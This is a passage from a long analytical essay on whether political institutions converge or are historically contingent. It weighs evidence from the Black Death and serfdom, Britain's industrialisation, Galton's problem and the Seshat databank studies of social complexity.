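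Because the cities were close together and otherwise similar, soil and climate are unlikely to explain the difference. But these results do not show that the outcome was contingent on a particular event. If western towns were stronger because of lasting advantages in geography or trade, serfdom might have declined there even without the plague. Cantoni and Yuchtman use "contingent" to describe an effect that depends on circumstances, and such an effect can be predictable.

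*Embracing Historical Contingency In Historical Political Economy* uses the example of Napoleon's invasion of Germany, which swept away many old legal privileges. The paper argues that modern institutions should help most when investment pays well. The invasion should therefore have had little effect on growth at first and a much larger one once industrial technology arrived in the second half of the nineteenth century, and the data show this pattern.

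The plague's effects also lasted longer for some outcomes than for others. *Pandemics and cities* finds that cities on average regained their earlier populations within two centuries. The effect of the largest population shock in European history on city populations had therefore mostly worn off by about 1550, while serfdom persisted in Eastern Europe.

### Whether better institutions win anyway

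The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) doubt that inferior options often survive when people would gain by switching. In Pierson's account of their argument, anyone who sees that a better standard is worth more than the cost of adopting it can make money by arranging the switch. The owner of a better keyboard, for example, could pay typists to retrain, then recover the expense from later sales. If a seemingly bad standard lasts, it may not be much worse than the alternative, or switching may cost more than it is worth. Critics have also disputed whether the better technology lost in the famous cases.

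This objection is mainly about waste, and a contingent outcome need not be wasteful. Driving on the left works about as well as driving on the right, so nobody can profit by switching a whole country over, and an early accident could determine which side people drive on for centuries. The objection is more serious where one institution is clearly better than another.

Pierson replies that political institutions have no such market. Nobody can patent a constitution or collect a share of the growth it produces. Someone who invents a better electoral system can't start a business to compete with the old one, and usually has to persuade politicians who won under it. Those politicians tend to care more about the next election than about benefits decades away, and many constitutions are deliberately hard to change. Voters also lack anything like prices to help them identify which institution is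 failing.

He makes exceptions for elections and international relations, where rivals do punish failure. Turchin's theory implies that the exception for international relations covers a large part of history. The two positions can apply over different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier survival illustration, selection took thousands of years to spread even a very useful institution. Increasing returns could preserve a worse institution for several centuries without stopping the better one from eventually spreading.

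### Whether early societies chose their institutions

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that institutions are contingent because people deliberately chose them, not because of accidents. They describe the world before farming as "a carnival parade of political forms" and say that even patriarchy and wage labour "never had to happen".

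One of Graeber and Wengrow's cases is the Cheyenne and Lakota of the nineteenth-century Great Plains, who spent most of the year in small groups without powerful chiefs. For the autumn bison hunt they gathered under leaders whose police could whip offenders and destroy their property, then dispersed again. Graeber and Wengrow infer that people could move between political systems and knew they were doing so.

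Graeber and Wengrow find similar freedom in early cities. Around 300 CE, Teotihuacan in Mexico, a city of about 100,000 people, stopped building pyramids and began housing ordinary residents in well-built apartment compounds, with no clear sign of a king. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, once had some 15,000 inhabitants but was empty by about 1400. Graeber and Wengrow think its people walked away from violent rulers, and that their successors designed constitutions to keep such rulers from returning.

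In *Stop Making Sense*, Morris (2022) accepts most of Graeber and Wengrow's facts but disputes what they infer from them. He argues that seasonal chiefs fit an evolutionary account, since large hunts needed coordination and the food supply could not support large groups for the rest of the year. He also thinks that cities without rich, powerful rulers were rare exceptions. His main objection is that Graeber and Wengrow never specify how many exceptions would refute the general pattern. He notes that societies left to themselves after a collapse tend to rebuild complex institutions within a few centuries, and suspects that North Americans would have done so too, though European conquest made that impossible to check.

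In *Resetting History's Dial?*, Scheidel (2022) regards Teotihuacan as the only solid case of a large early city without clear signs of highly centralised authority. He observes that Graeber and Wengrow first speculate that Uruk, in Mesopotamia, had popular assemblies, then later treat centuries of self-rule there as fact.

Scheidel also examines their claim that farming did not lead to states in any regular way. They count 15 to 20 regions where people domesticated plants independently. The earliest large societies all arose in such regions, and the regions that produced none mostly had low-yield crops or crops that were hard to store or tax, such as bananas and yams. Farming took thousands of years to become the main source of food, but he argues that a trap that closed slowly "was, in the end, a trap". He estimates that by about the year 1, up to three-quarters of humanity lived in four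 empires.

Like Richerson and Boyd, Scheidel thinks population growth helped trap people in farming. This is a form of increasing returns, but it pushed many societies in the same direction, like the urn that starts with 90 red balls. Graeber and Wengrow's evidence is therefore more relevant to how long people could avoid states and how varied early governments were than to whether states would eventually dominate.

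### Evidence that could decide

On the contingency view, the timing of a reform should often matter more than its size, as it does in the urn. A modest reform made while an institution is new should change its eventual form more than a much larger effort a century later. If late reformers usually succeed as easily as early ones, increasing returns are weak.

If institutions are contingent, similar societies that diverged should also stay different long after the original cause has gone. It would count against this view if their institutions usually converged again within a few generations, as the sizes of European cities did after the plague. Lasting differences would support the view only if the societies were alike before they diverged, since an old difference in geography could produce the same pattern.

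Another test is what happens after a measure fails by a few votes. If institutions are contingent, such measures will often never pass. If they usually pass within a decade or two, the vote affected only the timing. Historians still disagree about which of these patterns describes the abolition of slavery.

Finally, conditions before a critical juncture should not be enough to predict its result. Researchers could give experts descriptions of several societies just before a crisis, with names and dates removed, and ask them to forecast which institutions would survive. If the experts could reliably tell from the state of Europe in 1340 that the East would have serfs and the West would not, then the split was not contingent, even if the plague triggered it.

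## The case that the answer depends on the institution, or cannot be known

The convergence and contingency views could both be right, but about different institutions. In *Contingency and History*, the philosopher Sterelny (2016) asks what separates *fragile* trajectories, which a small change could have redirected, from *robust* ones, which would have survived many such changes. He makes no claim about history as a whole.

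### Fragile and robust trajectories

Sterelny argues that one important source of fragility is the rise of command-and-control institutions, such as armies and centralised states, because they let a few people's decisions redirect a whole society. He also argues that population-level processes, in which many people act separately within fairly stable institutions, are an important source of robustness.

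Sterelny illustrates the contrast with research on the outbreak of the First World War and on falling birth rates. In July 1914 a few monarchs, ministers and generals decided whether Europe went to war, and millions of men mobilised on their orders. A different decision in Vienna or Berlin could have kept those men at home that summer. Birth rates fell because millions of couples had fewer children, and the total would not have changed noticeably if a few thousand of them had decided differently.

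This helps settle the earlier dispute over whether societies behave like gases. Turchin's comparison works for birth rates, while Devereaux's objection about commanders works for wars. Oddly, if large states were bound to appear, then history converged on an institution that made later events more contingent, since no forager could have sent a million people to war.

Many outcomes depend on both commands and population-level processes. China's government, for example, intervened in a population-level process when it limited most urban couples to one child. Rulers can also have less control than they appear to. If a king's rivals would depose him for refusing to fight, replacing him with a more peaceful king might change little. To show that an outcome was fragile, a historian therefore has to show that someone else in the same post could have decided differently and kept that decision in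 effect, and the same test applies to whoever controls AI.

Popular history favours the fragile cases. In *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, the sociologist Collins gives two typical examples of events that supposedly changed everything: Hitler's survival of the First World War and Rome's defeat in the Teutoburg Forest in 9 AD. Both involve a dictator or an army, which fits the argument about command. But people can imagine a different death or battle much more easily than a different course for a slow change in how millions of people farm, so the popularity of these examples is weak evidence for that argument.

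### Naming the level of detail

An institution can also be convergent under one description and contingent under another. The American Constitution, for example, is convergent when described broadly as a state with taxation, but contingent when described as that particular constitution. The narrower description cannot be more probable, because every possible history that contains the Constitution also contains a state with taxation, while some histories with such a state lack the Constitution.

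Suppose we could rerun American history 100 times without the Philadelphia convention of 1787. Perhaps 95 reruns would produce a state with taxation, 40 would produce a written federal constitution, and three would produce a senate in which every state has equal votes. If contingency is one minus the probability of getting the institution anyway, the three scores are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.97. Two historians who agreed about every rerun could therefore still disagree about whether American government was convergent or contingent, if one was judging taxation and the other the senate.

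*How fragile was history?* (Lewis, 2018) applies the point to all of human history. Particular empires and world wars may look fragile, but a one-sentence summary, in which people foraged for most of their existence, then farmed, then industrialised, seems robust. Lewis suspects that timescale alone doesn't explain the difference, because intermediate factors can make some matters more contingent than others.

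The right level of detail for describing an institution depends on why someone is asking. "A state with taxation" covers both democracies and dictatorships, so even if societies converge on it, we can't infer whether their people can vote out their rulers. Researchers should choose the description before they look at the evidence. Otherwise they can drop details until the cases match and claim convergence, or add details until the cases differ and claim contingency.

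### Why Britain's lead proves little

Sceptics argue that even a precise claim may be impossible to settle. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts made the classic argument for this view in a 1977 article about why Britain industrialised before France. In an early version, *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975), he argued that the question was unanswerable and the wrong one to ask.

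He treated invention as a search with an uncertain result. Wages, markets and scientific knowledge affect a country's chance of success without guaranteeing it, so the country with the worse chance may still win a race that happens only once. Walsall, a third-division football club, beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0 in the FA Cup in the 1932–33 season, but would not necessarily have won most of a long series of matches.

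There was only one first industrial revolution, and historians have proposed many causes for it, so researchers cannot use their normal method of comparing many countries to estimate how much each factor hastened the decisive inventions. Crafts took these inventions to be two cotton-spinning machines, the spinning jenny and the water frame. Some supposed British advantages may even have been handicaps that historians count as advantages because Britain industrialized first. Early luck could also have raised the odds of later success, as in the Pólya urn, so Britain's clear lead in 1790 does not show that it had the better chance in 1740.

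The two economies had grown at similar rates, according to figures that Crafts took from the economist W. W. Rostow.

| | France, 1700 | France, 1780 | Britain, 1700 | Britain, 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Cotton consumption (million lb) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Foreign trade (£ million) | 9 | 22 | 13 | 23 |
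| Income per head (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

French inventors also came very close to the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. But Britain and France were less alike than their national totals make them look. In 1780, Britain used nearly twice as much cotton per head as France and had about three times as much foreign trade per head.

Crafts did not claim that Britain's success was pure luck, or that France had the better chance. He also separated the question of why Britain came first from that of why industrialisation began in the eighteenth century. In 1700, the chance that someone, somewhere would make the decisive inventions by 1800 may have been close to 1. If so, industrialisation was convergent, even if the country where it began was contingent.

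Rostow replied that this was no random walk. He argued that Britain stood out for the scale of its efforts to solve crucial technical problems and for the number of entrepreneurs who used the solutions. In a simple model where Britain and France search independently, each with a constant chance of success per year, the probability that Britain comes first is roughly its share of the two chances combined. If Britain was three times as likely as France to succeed in any given year, it would have come first about 75 percent of the time. But testing Rostow's explanation requires measuring effort without looking at who won, and France did well on one such measure. Crafts notes that France granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, and its laws probably led patent counts to understate French inventiveness.

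A single outcome is weak evidence of whether it was contingent or convergent. Suppose one theory gave Britain a 90 percent chance of industrialising first and another gave it 50 percent. Britain's success favours the first theory by only 1.8 to 1, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of 64 percent. If the race had happened ten times and Britain had won nine, the evidence would favour the first theory by about 40 to 1.

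Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, responds that by 1830 Britain led in industries ranging from papermaking to engineering and chemicals. So many successes were probably not luck, just as a coin that lands heads dozens of times in a row is probably not fair. He acknowledges that this depends on how independent the successes were. If Britain's lead in cotton gave it the machines, skills and money to lead elsewhere, they count as only one success, and the ratio is still close to 1.8 to 1.

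In *Why England?* (2006), Voigtländer and Voth simulated industrialization 1,000 times from the conditions of 1700, with random harvests. In their model, good harvests raise incomes, higher incomes increase demand for manufactured goods, and the growing use of machinery raises productivity. France had a less than 25 percent chance of moving into manufacturing faster than Britain, and China almost never came close. The main reason was that late marriage kept British birth rates low and incomes high. When they gave Britain a Chinese birth rate, the typical share of its workers in manufacturing in 1850 fell from 49 percent to 5 percent.

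These results suggest that luck mattered but that Britain was the favourite. However, Voigtländer and Voth calibrated the model to match Britain's actual growth, so the model already reflected the one known outcome. They also simulated luck only in harvests, whereas the original argument was mainly about luck in invention.

Another approach is to measure how much people in each country stood to gain from inventing. The economist Robert Allen calculated that around 1780 a spinning jenny returned 38 percent a year in England but only 2.5 percent in France, where a buyer would have needed about 15 percent to justify the purchase. *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2010) found that this gap depends heavily on how much the machine was used. Allen assumed it ran for 40 percent of the day, 250 days a year. If it ran for half the day, 300 days a year, the French return rises to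 18 percent, enough to justify buying one. Allen's data also imply that the jenny would have been profitable in England from 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it. High returns may have made the invention likely eventually, but they did not determine when it came.

*Is history probabilistic?* takes scepticism further. It accepts that social causes usually make their effects more likely without guaranteeing them, but denies that this lets anyone assign objective probabilities to the rise of states or democracies. Unlike throws of dice, revolts are affected by earlier ones, because rulers and rebels learn from them. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but rough comparisons may still be possible. For instance, people seem to have invented farming at least seven times, so the objection that we have only one observation applies much less to farming than to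 the first industrial revolution.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence is weak, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. Britain's success should move someone who was 90 percent confident in the first theory to 94 percent, and someone who was 10 percent confident to 17 percent. Each side therefore has a lot to gain by making the other prove its case.

Aylward (2019), in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, examines this problem in the debate over whether science had to reach its present results. People who think it did often treat their view as the default and tell their opponents to "put up or shut up" by describing a convincing alternative science. Aylward argues that neither side deserves to be the default, because science is too varied for one general answer, and that scholars should judge the question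 separately for each theory or field.

The same reasoning applies to institutions, although the challenge is easier to meet there because history has many working alternatives to most institutions, while alternatives to modern physics are hard to describe. It is still difficult to show that one of these alternatives could have arisen and lasted in the society in question.

Historians often lean towards contingency. Jackson (2026), in *Contingency from Braudel to Blumenberg*, reports that the word "contingency" or its derivatives appeared in 86 articles across the 96 issues of the *American Historical Review* since 2000, slightly less than one article per issue. The count does not measure whether historians used the word carefully, but Jackson also observes that many now use it for some mixture of accident and human agency, as an alternative to explaining causes.

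His remedy is to ask what an outcome was contingent on, which Ben-Menahem's definition also implies. The historian Fernand Braudel almost never used the word "contingency", but Jackson considers his work full of it because Braudel treats everyday life as dependent on geography, climate and population.

### Five disputed questions

The views lead to different expectations on five questions. Those who think contingency is local could explain away almost any answer afterwards, so they need to say in advance which institutions depend on command. Sceptics would have to moderate their doubts if several methods with different weaknesses kept producing the same answer.

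| Question | Institutions converge | Institutions are contingent | It depends on the institution | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do separate societies arrive at the same institutions? | Usually, under similar conditions | Often not, beyond a broad resemblance | More often where many people's separate choices produce them | Too few societies developed separately |
| How much of a society's path is trend? | Most of it, over centuries | Less, because early accidents set the direction | More where few decisions come from the top | A single path cannot separate trend from luck |
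| Do matched societies diverge under different institutions? | For a while, until competition or imitation closes the gap | Yes, and they stay apart | Yes, where rulers can impose and maintain the difference | An unnoticed earlier difference could explain any gap |
| Do the effects of shocks last? | They usually fade | Often, if the shock comes early or at a critical juncture | Longer if the shock changes who is in command | Other causes are too hard to rule out |
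| Do single people or decisions matter? | Mainly for timing and detail | Yes, especially at critical junctures | Yes, at the top of command institutions | Records cannot show what would have happened otherwise |

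## Do separate societies arrive at the same institutions?

The Americas and Eurasia come closest to being two independent cases. People reached the Americas during the last ice age and then had almost no contact with Eurasia until 1492. If institutions converge, both populations should have developed similar ones.

To a considerable extent, separate societies do arrive at the same institutions. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people began farming independently in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds, and fairly similar kinds of urbanisation followed in many of them. When the Spanish reached central Mexico in 1519, they found kings, nobles, priests, judges and tax collectors. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) estimate that the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan,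 had between 150,000 and 300,000 people. Naples, the largest city in the Habsburg empire that conquered Mexico, had about 224,000.

Farming was roughly as old in central Mexico as in southern Europe, but the Aztecs controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, about the area of Belgium, and North America never produced an empire on the scale of Rome. The comparison therefore supports convergence on cities and officials much better than convergence on very large empires.

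There are also too few isolated regions to prove much. Suppose ten of them had suitable conditions for a state and all ten developed one. If the chance in each region had been 74 percent, all ten would still have developed one about 5 percent of the time. With four regions, a chance of 47 percent in each would produce a state in all four about as often.

### Galton's problem

Researchers can get a bigger sample by comparing hundreds of societies, but most of these had neighbours, trading partners or common ancestors. In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton pointed out that societies are not separate cases if they copied a custom from each other or inherited it from the same source. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*.

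Suppose six of twelve societies have both kings and writing, and the other six have neither. If the societies developed separately and the two traits were unrelated, this perfect match would occur by chance once in 924 times. But suppose the first six descend from one society that had both traits, and the other six from one that had neither. Then there are only two separate cases, and they would match by chance half the time.

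Counting only independent inventions can leave very few cases. *A molecular clock for writing systems* (Fukui, 2026) presents a database of 300 systems of writing and notation but counts only four independent inventions of writing. The inventors of another 73 systems made up their own signs without copying anyone else's, but they already knew that writing existed. The idea of an institution can spread on its own, and archaeologists may find no evidence of how it spread.

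Galton's problem can also hide convergence. Fukui found that the odds of independent invention were about 18 times lower where writing already existed, presumably because people who can borrow a script have little reason to invent one. The wide spread of early scripts may therefore be the only reason writing was independently invented just four times. Once an institution has reached most of the world, nobody can observe how often other societies would have invented it themselves.

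### Comparing societies on a family tree

Biologists face the same problem when they compare related species, and they partly solve it by counting changes instead of species. If ten related islands all have chiefs and hereditary nobles, both may have arisen once, in the islanders' common ancestors. If so, the ten islands count as one case. If chiefs arose on five separate branches of the islanders' family tree and nobles followed each time, there are five cases.

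Researchers usually base the family tree of human societies on languages. Linguists use shared vocabulary to work out which languages split from which, and researchers place each society's institutions at the tips of the tree. They then calculate how probable the pattern at the tips would be under different rules for how institutions change.

Currie and colleagues describe this method's results for Island Southeast Asia and the Pacific. In the rule that fitted best, political hierarchy grows one level at a time and sometimes shrinks. Rules that let societies skip levels freely did not fit well. Hierarchy and inherited rank also tended to evolve together, so societies whose leaders ruled more than one village were more likely to have distinct classes of nobles and commoners. These regular sequences recurred along different branches, which is better evidence of convergence than a count of islands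 with chiefs.

The method accounts for shared ancestry much better than for borrowing, because a language tree does not show what neighbours on different branches learned from each other. Results from one language family may also not apply elsewhere. An analysis of 93 traditional cultures from the Austronesian language family supported the idea that human sacrifice strengthened elites' power, but when Turchin and colleagues tested that idea on a global sample, they found no reliable effect.

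### One dimension of social complexity

In the largest global comparison, *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues analysed 414 past polities from 30 places, using the Seshat databank. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each place, they identified the polity that held it at every hundred-year mark, in some cases from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE.

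They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: the polity's population, its territory, the population of its largest town, levels of hierarchy, specialised government, infrastructure, systems for recording information, kinds of written text, and money. They then used *principal component analysis* to find how many separate dimensions these nine characteristics contain.

Principal component analysis takes any number of measurements and finds the line along which the cases differ most, called the first principal component. It then calculates how much of the total variation lies along that line. For example, if we plotted a thousand people by height and arm length, the points would lie close to a sloping line, and each person's position along it would describe them almost as well as the two original measurements.

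The first component accounted for 77.2 percent of the variation in the nine characteristics, compared with about 11 percent, or one-ninth, if they had been unrelated. Correlations between pairs of characteristics ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. The result contradicted Turchin and colleagues' expectation of two dimensions, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else. Scheidel reports that Turchin's 2025 book repeats the analysis with 536 polities and gets 79 percent.

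Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds across continents. They set aside one region, used the other nine to work out how each characteristic depends on the rest, and then predicted the characteristics of the polities they had set aside. Their measure of accuracy is

1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error from guessing the region's average)

A score of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the average. Each region has nine scores, one for each characteristic.

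| Region predicted | Polities | Median score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| South America | 5 | 0.74 | −24.57 | 0.97 |
| Africa | 41 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| East Asia | 34 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Europe | 43 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.84 |
| Southeast Asia | 8 | 0.08 | −4.27 | 0.91 |

The North American scores are the study's best evidence of convergence. A model fitted without North American data predicted what North American polities were like, and those polities had not copied Eurasia. But these scores come from 11 polities, some of which succeeded one another in the same place. The very low South American score comes from only five. A model can score that low when the polities hardly differ on a characteristic, because guessing the average is then very accurate.

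Turchin and colleagues attribute the low scores elsewhere partly to small samples and partly to borrowing. A small society may adopt money or writing to deal with a large neighbour without developing the rest of the neighbour's institutions. If so, Galton's problem can weaken a correlation as well as inflate it.

### Why correlated traits are weaker evidence than repeated origins

A correlation between social traits, even a perfect one, does not show how many times an institution arose independently. If one society had invented officials, records and courts together, and every other society had copied the whole set, the three would correlate perfectly despite having a single origin. If ten isolated societies, some small and some large, had each invented courts, courts would correlate only weakly with size, although they had arisen ten times.

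The 2018 result describes what large polities tend to have once they exist. The 2022 study by Turchin and colleagues has more direct evidence on how often they arise. It covered 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE and recorded whether each had a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres before 1500 CE. Such a state appeared in 77 percent of the regions, most often about two thousand years after farming did. This suggests that farming usually but not always leads to large states, although many of the regions bordered one another and so were not independent cases.

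The choice of variables also affects the result. Three of the nine characteristics measure size, and scholars already associated the other six with large states. Characteristics chosen because they are expected to rise together will tend to produce a single dimension. Adding nine more that were unrelated to the first nine and to each other would lower the first component's share of the variance from 77 percent to about 39 percent, without any change in the societies themselves.

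Seshat's nine characteristics leave out institutions that may not vary with a society's size, such as whether rulers answered to an assembly, whether people could own slaves and whether daughters could inherit. Turchin and colleagues mention the Aranda of Australia, whose marriage rules are highly complicated but do not count as complexity on this scale. They argue that if their choice of characteristics had favoured particular cultures, the correlations would have been lower and would have differed between regions. That is a good answer to the charge of Western bias, but neither this argument nor expanding the sample to 536 polities shows that political and family institutions would also correlate with size.

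The gap between villages and empires may also explain much of the single dimension. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 societies from an improved version of Seshat's data by similarity and found two clearly separate groups, which they divided into five smaller ones. When data fall into two distant groups, traits that distinguish the groups will correlate strongly overall, even if they vary independently within each group. To learn whether empires converge on the same institutions, we would need to run the analysis on empires alone.

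### Testing causes with a century's delay

To explain why the characteristics rise together, Turchin and colleagues used data on 373 societies in 35 places to test 17 possible causes from rival theories. Some theories hold that states grew because they provided useful things such as irrigation, roads and markets. Others emphasise class conflict, religion, farming or war. Turchin's own theory, cultural multilevel selection, predicts that war matters most.

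A simple correlation cannot show whether war made states large or large states made more war. The 2022 study therefore used *lagged* data, meaning that it compared possible causes in one century with results in the next. In words, its equation was

scale next century = scale now + neighbours' scale now + scale now of societies with related languages + possible causes now + chance

with each term multiplied by a weight that the data determine. Including present scale means that a cause gets credit only for predicting change, rather than for being common in societies that were already large. The terms for neighbours and language relatives are an attempt to correct for Galton's problem. Close neighbours count more than distant ones, and societies that share a language count twice as much as those whose languages are merely closely related.

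Turchin and colleagues tested equations with all 131,072 combinations of the 17 causes and ranked them by a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra terms. They did this separately for social scale, levels of hierarchy and specialised government. Equations combining farming and war ranked highest for all three. The strongest single predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry, which, by their equation, roughly doubles a polity's expected size in the following century. An equation that scores more than 10 points worse than the best one has essentially no support, and the best equations that combined farming with the state's useful functions scored 23 to 63 points worse.

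The models explained about 90 percent of the variation between societies, partly because they included terms for each society's own past. Most large polities are still fairly large a century later, so a forecast of no change would also do well. Without those terms, the models explained between 58 and 71 percent.

Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that lagging the data doesn't rule out a hidden cause of both war and growth. They also could not separate the effect of iron from that of cavalry, because the two spread across Eurasia almost together. They do have a good argument against reverse causation, because stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, rather than large states, invented cavalry. An earlier analysis, *Rise of the war machines*, likewise found that military technology depended on world population, connections between regions, iron and horse riding, while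 the size and sophistication of individual states played no major role.

But the same history means the result supports convergence less than it first appears to. According to Turchin and colleagues, people invented mounted warfare only once. If very large empires needed it, they depended on that one invention and on horses surviving in Eurasia after they had died out in the Americas. Another people might have learned to fight on horseback a few centuries later, but we cannot tell from the data because cavalry, like writing, spread too fast for anyone to reinvent it.

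The return of horses to the Americas offers stronger support for the theory. After the Spanish brought them, the Comanches built a confederation that dominated the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth century and had much in common with the nomadic confederations of the Eurasian steppe. Similar technology in a similar landscape produced similar politics, although European trade and guns had arrived at about the same time.

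The Incas are a harder case for the claim that cavalry drove the growth of giant empires. They built the only empire in the Americas of more than a million square kilometres, without horses or iron. Turchin and colleagues again point to llamas, which carried supplies, but Scheidel says that the 2022 study glossed over the difficulty. The case still supports convergence, because the Incas built such an empire in isolation and without the technology that supposedly made it possible.

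### Missing data and moralising gods

Seshat's most serious failure concerned religion. Some scholars think that belief in *moralising gods*, who punish people for wronging one another, helped strangers cooperate and so allowed societies to grow. In 2019 several of the researchers who built the databank reported in *Nature* that complex societies appeared first and moralising gods later. The paper was influential evidence that such beliefs were a result of large societies and not a precondition for them.

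According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Beheim and colleagues showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the *Nature* team had recoded them as evidence that moralising gods were absent. When Beheim's group used only the observed data, or filled the gaps by standard methods, the result reversed. The *Nature* team retracted its paper in 2021.

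The error is serious because gaps in the record are not random. Imagine a society that believed in moralising gods from the year 0, grew large by 300 and first wrote about its religion in 400. If researchers code the undocumented centuries as "absent", the belief seems to appear a century after the society grew large, when it actually appeared three centuries before. Since large societies are more likely to leave written records, the same mistake will recur across many societies and look like a general rule.

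In their 2018 paper, Turchin and colleagues warned that replacing unknown entries with "absent" tends to bias results. About 3,700 of their 21,000 data points were missing. They estimated each one from the society's other characteristics, added random error, and repeated the process 20 times to see how much the results varied. This method is far better than assuming absence, but it assumes that poorly documented societies followed the same patterns as well-documented ones, which is part of what the study set out to test.

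Some members of the team later concluded that warfare, supported by available resources, had contributed to both social complexity and moralising religion, and that neither had directly caused the other (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, 2022).

In their 2022 study of complexity, Turchin and colleagues coded a weapon or type of armour as absent whenever they had no evidence that a society used it, a decision similar to the one that undermined the *Nature* paper. They argue that their measure is sound because, where the record is good, it correlates at over 0.9 with direct signs of how severe warfare was. But the rule is more likely to cause errors where the record is poor, among early and small societies whose weapons may not have survived. Their strongest predictor, iron and cavalry, comes from separate maps and does not depend on this rule.

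### How independent the studies are

Galton's problem also applies to studies that use the same databank, because an error in the data can reappear in all of them. In a review published in November 2026, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that 38 of 127 works on cliodynamics (29.9 percent) engage with Seshat. Sixteen use its data or design tests around it, 14 describe the databank or its tools, and eight discuss or criticise it. Turchin wrote or co-wrote 44 of the 127 works (34.6 percent). Agreement among the works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected teams, though these figures don't show that anything is wrong.

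The research has also neglected the regions where further study could be most informative. Of the 93 works with an identifiable geographical subject, 61 make global or multi-continental comparisons and only two focus on Latin America. None focuses on Southeast Asia or Oceania, where the 2018 predictions were least accurate. One of the Latin American works, by the archaeologist Wernke, uses the Incas to question how Seshat represents sovereignty and technology. The Incas kept records on knotted cords and ran their empire largely without money, so a scale that includes writing, texts and money may well understate how organised they were.

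In 2026 the archaeologist Gary Feinman, the economist Oded Galor and Nikolay Kradin, a specialist in the origins of states, criticised Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation*. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, the critics question whether patterns across a sample of societies support the book's causal conclusions. Feinman and Kradin co-authored the 2022 study, so not all the critics reject the whole approach.

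Most historians have ignored the debate. When Scheidel checked the 20 most recent citations of Turchin's 2003 book *Historical Dynamics*, only one came from a work of history, a paper on Byzantium. This is a practical problem because specialists in a period are the most likely to notice when someone has coded it wrongly.

### Data that would settle the question

Turchin and colleagues call for much more data on Africa and the Americas, and for data on fishing societies that developed large hierarchies, such as those of Peru, the Baltic and the Pacific coast of North America. Data on fishing societies would show whether hierarchy depends on farming or only on a plentiful food supply that people can store or defend. Places where iron arrived long before cavalry, or cavalry before iron, would help separate the effects of the two.

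To measure convergence directly, researchers would also need a list of origins. For each institution, they would identify every region that had suitable conditions before any contact with a society that already had it, and record whether the institution arose there, when, and in what form. They would have to include regions where it did not arise, because they could not calculate a rate without them. They would also have to record unknown cases as unknown, and the people coding the evidence should not know which theory it is meant to test.

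The list should include institutions that large states don't obviously need, such as slavery, elected councils and inheritance by the eldest son. If isolated states of similar size usually matched on these too, convergence would extend well beyond bureaucracy. If they matched only on officials, records and tax collectors, size would determine how a state is administered but not who rules it or whom it serves.

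## How much of a society's path is trend and how much is chance?

Societies can end up alike after taking very different routes. The single dimension of complexity that Turchin and colleagues found in 2018 can't show those routes, because principal component analysis treats the centuries of a polity's history as separate cases and doesn't use their order.

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020) plot points along a wavy line that runs from left to right to show how an exact pattern can be mistaken for noise. Anyone who knows a point's horizontal position can calculate its height, but the analysis attributes 98 percent of the variation to the left-right direction, so the ups and downs look like leftover noise.

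### Scale, then information, then scale again

Shin and colleagues found a similar wave in the Seshat data when they reanalysed the 2018 study and added the second component, which accounts for only 6 percent of the variation. This component falls when a polity's territory, capital and population grow faster than its other characteristics, and rises when writing, money and texts do. As polities became more complex overall, on average it fell, then rose, then fell again. Polities therefore tended to grow first in scale, then in their ability to process information, then in scale again.

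Shin and colleagues call the first turning point, at about −2.5 on the main dimension, the Scale Threshold, and the second, at about −0.5, the Information Threshold. Iceland was near the first in 1000 CE. The Kansai region of Japan was just short of the second in 400 CE and had passed it by 500. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's. The researchers suggest that a polity without good records can grow only so far, and that better records allow it to grow further.

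Nearly all the Old World regions followed this order, but the six in the Americas mostly did not. Cahokia peaked just short of the Scale Threshold in about 1200. Only Cuzco, under the Incas, passed the Information Threshold, with very low scores for writing and money relative to its size. The proposed explanation is that most American societies lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads, so they stayed too small to need writing. If so, writing may be convergent among societies above a certain size, while reaching that size depends on the local animals. But the sample omitted the Maya, who had writing, as well as Teotihuacan and the Aztecs.

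Polities started out fairly similar, differed most between the two thresholds, and became much more alike beyond the second. Part of the paper's discussion places this divergence before the first threshold instead, so it is safer to say only that polities differed more below the second threshold than above it. Shin and colleagues suggest that competition becomes fiercer as societies grow, so large polities either adopt similar traits or disappear. Turchin's theory predicts this.

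However, they warn that the final convergence may simply reflect variables reaching their maximum. Once two empires both have the highest scores for written records and coinage, Seshat can't register further differences between them, just as an easy exam can't distinguish between the best students.

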